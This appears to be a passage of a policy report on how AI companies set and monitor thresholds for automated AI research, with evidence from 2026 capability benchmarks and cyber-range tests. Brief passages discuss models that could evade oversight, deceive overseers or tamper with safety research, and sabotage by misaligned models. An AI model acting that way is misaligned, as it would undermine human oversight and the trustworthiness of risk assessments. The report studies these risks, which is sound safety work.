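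A minimum generation time helps an if-then commitment in one respect, because it lets a company test every new model before using it to build the next. But if progress keeps accelerating while the generation time stays the same, the improvement from each model to the next gets larger. One model might leave the pace of research below 2x and its successor take it past 3x, even though the trend is smooth. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Averages would miss such a jump, so only Davidson's second sign could reveal it, and only if the company tested the new model before letting it do research.

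### Seeing the start in time

Newer work has done little to narrow the disagreement. METR (2026) summarised a paper by two of its researchers and seven economists on when AI's contribution becomes strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration early, as could AI skills that improve research but little else. METR did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain link was how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Davidson's task test depends on that link, because the company has to know what level of performance would be safe.

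Chan and colleagues report that AI's contribution to AI research has not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Most of this information exists only inside the companies, and existing reporting rules either do not properly cover internal use of AI for research or do not specify which measurements to report. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard even to define precisely when an intelligence explosion has begun.

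They recommend that governments prepare in advance and carry out their plans as evidence emerges, which is an if-then approach. Eth and Davidson go further and warn that by the time clear signs appear, it may be too late to make the necessary changes. If they are right, a company has to act on the results of a test of research tasks while its measured progress still looks normal. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up research would then have to accept a pause before seeing any speed-up.

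## How AI companies test for automated AI research

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and each company looks for two signs, as Davidson proposed. The forward-looking sign is what a model could do, which a company can test before its researchers come to rely on the model. The backward-looking sign is how much AI progress has already sped up. A measured speed-up is harder to dispute than a test result, but companies can measure it only after it has begun, so it gives no advance warning.

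### The three thresholds

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, provided that AI research automation plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Anthropic counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, so it can act on a forecast.

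Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google does not say how much faster. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. The wording leaves unclear whether the model must be able to replace every such team or only one.

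The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the top level for AI self-improvement "Critical". A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 take about four weeks, a fifth of the time they took in 2024. At the "High" level, below "Critical", the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

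| Company | Forward-looking sign | Backward-looking sign |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost | AI progress is twice as fast, or Anthropic expects it to be |
| Google | AI could replace any team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI has made progress "substantially" faster |
| OpenAI | AI is a superhuman research scientist | AI progress has been five times as fast for several months |

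OpenAI's lagging indicator comes very late. If "several months" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, or about three generations of models, before it could be sure the indicator had appeared.

### Comparing the numbers

Anthropic's doubling and Davidson's threefold threshold describe almost the same situation. Anthropic measures all AI progress, including growth in computing power, while Davidson measures only software progress. In Anthropic's illustration of an ordinary year, computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold gain, or ninefold together. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of software progress.

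Davidson treated that speed as the danger itself and wanted a company to act earlier, when the pace of software progress had doubled. By his standard, Anthropic's threshold leaves no buffer unless the company declares it met based on a forecast. The comparison is approximate because the two use different baselines.

On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold pace requires software to improve nine times as fast. The formula from the previous section gives how much research labour each pace would take. In it, *ρ* describes how well labour can replace computing power.

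| *ρ* | Labour needed for Anthropic's doubling | Labour needed for OpenAI's fivefold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 times today's | 81 times |
| −0.2 | 12 times | About 500 times |
| −0.4 | 22 times | Impossible |

At −0.4, AI progress could become more than three times as fast without OpenAI's lagging indicator ever appearing.

The table also shows why researcher productivity is a poor measure of the pace of progress. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. By the same formula, doubling productivity would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast and total progress about 1.2 times as fast. The way a company's staff work could change greatly while the company was still far from the threshold.

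### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024, for AI that could significantly advance AI development, because it feared that rapid and unpredictable progress might outrun its ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it split this threshold into a lower one, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and a higher one, the ability to cause dramatic acceleration.

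On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower, entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both thresholds and no longer included an entry-level one. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work no longer meets the AI research threshold, because Anthropic would still need its senior researchers.

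This change can be partly defended. When a model crossed the old entry-level threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that a model with the wrong goals would sabotage its work. The new policy covers sabotage under a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets. That threshold may well apply before a model can replace a junior researcher. But nothing in the new policy replaces the entry-level threshold as a warning of acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

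Anthropic corrected the new definition twice within five months. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year, which readers could take to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. In July, it addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by about as much. It decided that this case would not meet the threshold, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

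Suppose that good ideas are getting harder to find and chips are scarce, so that without AI, progress would fall to 40 percent of its earlier rate. AI makes research 2.5 times as fast, which brings progress back to its earlier rate, so under the July wording Anthropic has not crossed its threshold. The company reasoned that a balance like this might well continue, leaving no strong reason to expect acceleration. That is fair if the slowdown is permanent. If it comes mainly from a shortage of chips, a new data centre could end it, and the pace could then rise quickly towards 2.5 times the old rate. Anthropic would already have had the AI that made this possible, but its measure of progress would not have shown it.

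Google has also moved towards judging models by what they have already done. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included machine learning research among its first four areas of concern. The lower threshold in that area was a model that *could* significantly accelerate AI research, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its early warning tests often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". The current acceleration level has no multiplier, and a model reaches it only after the company has used the model to speed up progress.

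Google still aims to get advance notice through what it calls alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below its main levels to flag that a model might reach a level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the safety buffer, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. This is a sensible way to handle fast but continuous progress. It is less useful against a jump, because Google can widen the buffer only after it notices that progress has sped up.

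### How a company decides

A company has three main ways to find out how close it is to automated research. It can give its models research tasks, ask its staff how much the models help, or measure how fast its AI is improving.

OpenAI has used a test made from 20 research and engineering problems that its staff ran into, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. These problems are much closer to real research than textbook questions are. But because there are only 20, a model that solved ten could plausibly have a true success rate on such problems of anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The test also uses problems that people had already identified, while much of a researcher's value lies in deciding which problems to work on.

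Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's automated tests, which made them uninformative, so the company had to rely on its staff. According to the model's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They estimated that the model made them between 30 and 700 percent more productive, with a median of 100 percent.

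Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random, their answers would be compatible with as many as one in six employees thinking that the model could replace a junior colleague. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Those tools were much weaker than Opus 4.6, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were wrong, but it is a reason not to base a threshold on their estimates.

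The survey was strong enough to rule out a doubling of the pace of progress in February 2026, even if its errors were large. The median respondent reported a gain of 100 percent, or being twice as productive, which by the earlier calculation would make total progress about 1.2 times as fast. If everyone had gained 700 percent, like the most enthusiastic respondent, progress would still have been only 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast. But large errors could easily have hidden the crossing of the entry-level threshold, which is what Anthropic was trying to rule out.

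Google gives a good reason to measure a company's own progress. With weapons or cyberattacks, outsiders may work much harder than the developer to get dangerous help out of a model, so tests have to allow for methods the developer has not tried. Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own researchers should be among the first to find out if a model could greatly speed up that research. This makes a company less likely to miss that ability altogether, though the company finds out only by using the model.

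### The findings of 2026

For most of 2026, the companies' published conclusions were reassuring. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as its more specialised model, Claude Mythos 5, but "not close to substituting" for its research staff. It also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 well below its researchers and engineers, and assessed the risk from automated research as low.

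These findings show whether a model could replace everyone, but they show much less about how far AI had already sped up research. Anthropic had been more forthcoming about that when it released Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. A passage from the system card, reproduced in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, mentions "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Because of this ability, Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help customers build leading language models, for example with training systems or AI chip design.

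According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, filters detect such requests, and the model then either refuses them or passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The article mentions a message telling users about the switch, but the system card says users will not be able to see the safeguards against building AI. Either way, Anthropic introduced the safeguard well before it declared its threshold crossed, as it had done with biological weapons. This safeguard also protects the company from competitors, since it restricts customers but not Anthropic's own researchers.

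Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research, meaning acceleration of the whole research process. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Both conclusions can be true because the remaining human work limits the total speed. Suppose that AI does some share of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, one step after another. Then

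speed of the whole process = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × share automated)

| Share automated | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1x |
| 30 percent | 1.4x |
| 50 percent | 1.8x |
| 75 percent | 3.1x |
| 90 percent | 5.3x |

Automating the first 30 percent of the work barely changes the pace, but going from 75 to 90 percent adds more than twice the original pace. The model leaves out the time that experiments need and any work that people and AI can do side by side, but it agrees well with Davidson's estimate that a threefold speed-up requires AI to do more than 75 percent of research tasks. Steady progress in automating components can therefore produce an acceleration that arrives late and then grows quickly. A company that waits for end-to-end acceleration would see little sign of it during the long early stage, when it has the most time to prepare. The share of tasks automated,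 which Google evidently also looks at, would be a better early warning.

Google's finding also applies only to one model at one time. On 28 October, Google introduced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) emphasised the model's ability to carry out long tasks, which matters a great deal for research because a project can take weeks. Under Google's framework, a later version needs a full new assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. To decide whether they have, Google must judge how far research has been automated.

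### Anthropic's declaration in November

Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its AI research threshold, though it had recently said that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human staff. The two statements are consistent only because the threshold has two parts. Anthropic based the declaration on its rate of progress and its expectations, not on a claim that a current model could replace its researchers.

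This is a point in favour of the words "observe or expect". They allowed the company to act on a trend while its models still failed the test of replacing everyone. Under a backward-looking threshold, it would have had to wait until it had measured a full doubling. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a benchmark score, so a company that preferred not to declare the threshold crossed could avoid doing so by lowering its forecast.

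Anthropic's strongest obligations fit awkwardly with a declaration of this kind because they attach to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, rather than to a rate of progress. These obligations are conditional promises to delay and a requirement for outside review. The promises to delay can apply to a model that Anthropic will develop imminently, so a forecast could trigger them if the conditions about competitors also held. The outside review depends on whether a Risk Report covers a highly capable model. If the declaration refers only to future models, Anthropic's next report might not cover one, even though the company has declared the threshold met.

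The declaration did trigger Anthropic's own plan for this threshold, which is mostly security research, monitoring and testing. In its stricter recommendations to the whole industry, Anthropic warns that by the time a company has passed the threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research on which risk assessments depend, and may be good enough at deception to tamper with it. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect. A late warning is also worse because the tools for interpreting it may have become less trustworthy.

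### What Google and OpenAI would do

Google requires a safety case for any model that reaches either of its levels for AI research. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An authorized person must approve it before Google releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research. Google can keep developing the model without this approval.

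Google also recommends stronger security at each level. At the automation level, it recommends exceptional protection for the weights even if this slows innovation considerably, but adds that the whole industry must adopt this protection. The framework lets Google accept weaker protection that matches what other companies use for similar models. Anthropic took a similar position in 2026, when it stopped promising to meet its strictest requirements on its own.

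OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains the firmest written commitment. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The halt therefore lasts only until OpenAI has written a standard it considers adequate.

OpenAI has since applied the Critical level to cyberattacks. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, but later announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities because tests and expert opinion were inconclusive. OpenAI (2026) then described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity and the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A Critical rating evidently does not prevent release once OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient.

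If companies treated "we cannot rule it out" as a positive result in tests for automated AI research, they would not need to prove that a model is a superhuman scientist, and would probably reach a decision many months earlier. They would also have more false alarms, and a false alarm about self-improvement could be much more damaging than one about hacking. Filters can stop customers from using a model to attack power grids while the company goes on selling it for other purposes. But the risk from automated research comes from the company's own use of the model, so the corresponding safeguard is to give up some of the speed that makes the model valuable to the company.

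### Did the warnings come in time?

Whether companies declared their thresholds crossed in time depends on what counts as the start of acceleration. If any measurable help counts, none did. By the time it released Fable 5, Anthropic was already describing its models as able to speed up their own development, but it declared its threshold crossed only later. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Such estimates help check what companies report about themselves. But this one concerns the speed of research, which can rise a good deal before total progress doubles, and outsiders lack most of the data needed to measure either.

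If the start is a doubling of total progress, Anthropic was probably still approaching it when it made its declaration. The company expected dramatic acceleration but did not claim that any model had already replaced its staff. Google's October finding is consistent with this, because Google was describing its own research at the time, while Anthropic was partly describing the future. The two companies may also be progressing at different speeds. Neither finding is evidence that research automation arrived in a single jump, since both companies describe AI taking over parts of the work while people did the rest.

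The evidence can't place the declaration much more precisely than that. To know how much AI has sped up progress, a company has to know how fast it would have progressed without AI, which gets harder as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's baseline comes from a period before AI contributed significantly. That period is further in the past with every new generation of models, and hiring, chips and research methods have changed since. The randomised trials Davidson proposed could help, but they measure individual productivity more easily than the pace of the whole company.

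In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit research group, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be part of very different arrangements.

Suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as fast at two companies. At the first, people choose the experiments, read the results and decide what goes into the next model, while AI writes the code. At the second, thousands of AI agents do all of this and people read a weekly summary. Neither company has reached any of the three thresholds, but people have much less control at the second, which could speed up further just by running more agents. Relatedly, Google predicts that acceleration will come from systems of models built into workflows,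 not from a model alone.

A threshold could therefore depend on how a company uses AI for research. Staff can tell that they have put agents in charge of experiments without estimating what would have happened if they hadn't used AI. Google already has a rule like this, which requires approval before a model that has reached one of its levels automates AI research. Even the lowest of the relevant levels can trigger the rule. A model reaches it by understanding its situation and being able to evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. But Google must first find that the model has reached a level, and the only full assessment with a fixed deadline comes before the model's first release outside the company, when researchers could already have been using it for months.

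Anthropic's version avoids that problem but requires less. Its Risk Reports must cover any model the company deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whether or not the model has crossed the AI research threshold. This trigger is among the least dependent on gradual progress in the three policies, because a company knows when it starts using AI this way, however suddenly the ability arrived. But it requires only a report, and Anthropic publishes those every three to six months. If the pace of AI progress had doubled, six months would bring a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

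## The capability gains of 2026 as a test of continuity

Company thresholds for automated research depend on how fast AI is improving, and outside testers measured that closely in 2026. People disagree about whether the results show gradual progress. Three separate questions matter for an if-then commitment: whether the curve was smooth, whether anyone forecast it, and whether tests gave a warning that people could use. The answers can differ. A smooth curve still surprises people if it is steeper than they expected. A jump that nobody forecast may do no harm if the developer tests the new model before anyone uses it. And a test that has run out of hard tasks gives no warning, even if progress is steady.

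### Jumps in older technologies and older models

AI Impacts based its view of jumps in AI partly on a survey of past technologies. The group looked for events that advanced some measure of progress more than the earlier trend would have in a century. By 2020 it had found ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Such jumps are rare, but the list would be hard to turn into a probability for AI, because the group searched for jumps and any technology can be measured in many ways.

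Even in the clearest case, the size of the jump depended heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but the group found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive.

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were absent in smaller models but appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring caused most of these jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the chance of passing is the product of the chances of getting each digit right, as in the ten-step attack in the first section, so steady improvement on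 each digit looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

That did not settle the matter, because the all-or-nothing result is often the one people care about. An attacker who completes nine steps out of ten has not shut down the power grid. Du and colleagues (2024) also found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their training error fell below a certain point, even with partial credit.

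Schaeffer's argument has a practical use for if-then commitments. If a partial-credit measure rises smoothly before an all-or-nothing measure jumps, a developer can watch the partial-credit measure for early warning. But the developer has to choose the right measure beforehand, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after the jumps had happened.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure on which AI progress looks smooth. METR times skilled people on a large set of software tasks and has AI agents attempt the same ones. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a person, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person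 an hour, however long the model takes.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of as much as 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 over those 20 months would imply a slower doubling time of about 4.2 months, but the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks and are not directly comparable.

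Horizons have been doubling faster. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that they had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter still. He also observed that companies had greatly expanded one kind of training and built several models much larger than GPT-4 without producing a very large jump. This is fairly good evidence for continuity, because the companies had taken unusually big steps and got only somewhat faster progress.

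Some of the smoothness comes from how the measure works. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, so there are usually some at the edge of a model's ability, and a slightly better model moves slightly further along the scale. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Steady improvement in the underlying ability would look like a leap in the first range and a slowdown in the second.

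METR could hardly have detected a jump at the top of its scale, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The data were therefore compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold leap. The tasks METR has added since then help, but each new set is useful only until models can do most of it.

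Horizons also mainly measure work that a computer can check. METR's November tests included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new evaluations for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, for which it had too little data to be confident. Companies can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but doing this for a skill like choosing a research direction is much harder.

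### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The test counts how many actions a player needs, so a model cannot do well by trying everything.

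When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. That summer the organisation still called it "hard for today's AI". The table shows how the record rose on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The last column converts each score into odds, the ratio of success to failure. The conversion is rough because the score also depends on efficiency.

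| Model | Date (2026) | Score | Odds compared with the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before July | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 5.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 79% | 2 times |

The figures up to July come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*. The last figure comes from Mowshowitz's November review of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released eight days after Fable 5.2, scored 70.3 percent on the same setup.

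In percentage points, the jump from 7.8 to 62.7 in eight weeks looks like a clear discontinuity, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls it "a noticeable step-function change". In odds, no single model stands out, and the steps shrink over time. The better scale depends on the question. Percentages are more useful for judging whether AI can now learn an unfamiliar game, and odds are more useful for finding a break in the trend. On either scale, the whole rise took about eight months.

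Other tests did not show it. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent and GPT-6 scored 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the version before ARC-AGI-3. Those scores were close to the maximum, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero for much of the spring. A test can measure the difference between two models only if each model passes some of it and fails some of it.

Some of the gain came from the setup rather than the model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent because the official setup threw away its reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the same model with settings that kept its reasoning and claimed a higher score than Opus 5's, which implies at least a fourfold gain without new training. The setup also made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 percent with similar settings. A company that had set a threshold using the official setup would have badly underestimated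 what its customers could do with the model. Krueger warned about this kind of failure in 2023.

The setup doesn't explain the whole gain, because GPT-6 Astra also did eight times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard setup. ARC Prize's observations suggest another cause. Once a leading model understands the rules of a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had guessed before the launch that models would need many more actions than people even in the games they solved. Understanding seems to be close to all-or-nothing in each game, so a modest improvement in working out rules can turn many failures into near-perfect results at once.

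### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

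AISI also counted the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply about 95 percent reliability at each step, and an average of 22 would imply nearly 98 percent. That small gain would raise the share of complete attacks from about 22 percent to about 46 percent. The real shares were zero and 30 percent, perhaps because the later steps are harder than the earlier ones. Either way, someone who tracked the step count, rather than only complete attacks, would have expected complete attacks before they happened.

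OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the attack, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which follows many of the usual defensive practices and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models ran with their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave them some extra access at the start. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed it.

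Other tests of the same two generations of OpenAI models found a large but much less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, hard | 17% | 39% |
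| Irregular, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings evidently didn't match how difficult the tasks were for the model. Zero Energy is a single network, so repeated runs of it are much more alike than a varied set of tasks. A model that can find one way in will probably find it again, so it tends towards succeeding in none of the runs or all of them.

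Gradual improvement can be seen in the time and cost of a break-in but not in the success rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Both models scored perfectly, but an attacker could use the second to attempt more than twice as many networks for the same money.

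### Who saw it coming

Most forecasters expected less progress than this. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

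Todd's own forecasts were among the faster ones, but some were still far too slow. In 2025 he expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof.

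These errors are not evidence of a jump. Todd attributes many of his to two mistakes about a fairly steady trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly slow again. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that capabilities could rise a long way before the effect showed up in growth figures.

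The testers also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

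It is less clear whether Cotra underestimated progress, because the answer depends on which tasks one counts. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her first forecast, but METR used a harder set of tasks.

One attraction of if-then commitments is that they don't require anyone to predict when a model will cross a threshold. But the developer still has to forecast this to decide when to start building safeguards. Suppose a company had used AISI's November 2025 doubling time to plan for a cyber threshold at three times its current model's level. It would have expected nearly 13 months to prepare. At the doubling time AISI estimated three months later, it had about seven and a half, so it would have been five months short even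 though progress was continuous under both estimates.

### How long a threefold buffer lasts

The same calculation works for METR's trend. If a developer acts when a model's time horizon is a third of the dangerous level,

time until the danger level = doubling time × log₂ 3

A threefold increase takes about 1.58 doublings (log₂ 3), so at a doubling time of 3.6 months the buffer lasts about 5.7 months. At the long-run doubling time of 210 days, it would have lasted nearly 11 months. A smooth trend has therefore cut the time the same buffer provides almost in half.

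With a buffer of 5.7 months, the hypothetical company in the first section could respond in time only by halting, and it would have three weeks to spare. If a company tests every six months, the interval Anthropic chose in 2024, the whole buffer could pass between two tests.

The buffer also has to cover measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a threefold buffer lasts only about six weeks. If the error goes the other way, the buffer lasts ten months, and people who doubt the danger would have good reason to complain that the company had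 stopped too early.

### Warnings before release

In cybersecurity, tests did give a warning before release. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. Those four days were enough time to keep an existing safeguard switched on, but not to build a new one.

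Zero Energy would have been a poor early warning by itself, because a developer who relied on it would have seen complete failure in one generation and complete success in the next. Irregular's graded tests would have been more useful, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already succeeded at about one task in six. Zero Energy was also late. AISI started building the range after April and spent five months on it, so it can hardly have been ready before September, when GPT-6 came out. The timing condition should also include the time needed to build a test, since at the current pace more than one doubling occurs during a five-month project.

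So the warnings of 2026 depended more on testing each model before release than on smooth progress. This is encouraging for if-then commitments about weapons or hacking, where the harm usually begins after people outside the company get access to the model. Testing before release offers much less protection against dangers that begin inside the company.

The evidence for continuity is also weaker than the long, straight line on METR's chart suggests. If none of the 26 models in Fithian's data had jumped far ahead of the trend, and each model is treated as an independent trial, the record would still be compatible with a chance of about 11 percent that any given model will do so. Even at 5 percent, the chance of at least one such jump in the next ten models would be about 40 percent. The next models may also differ from the last 26. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,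 2026) reports METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research.

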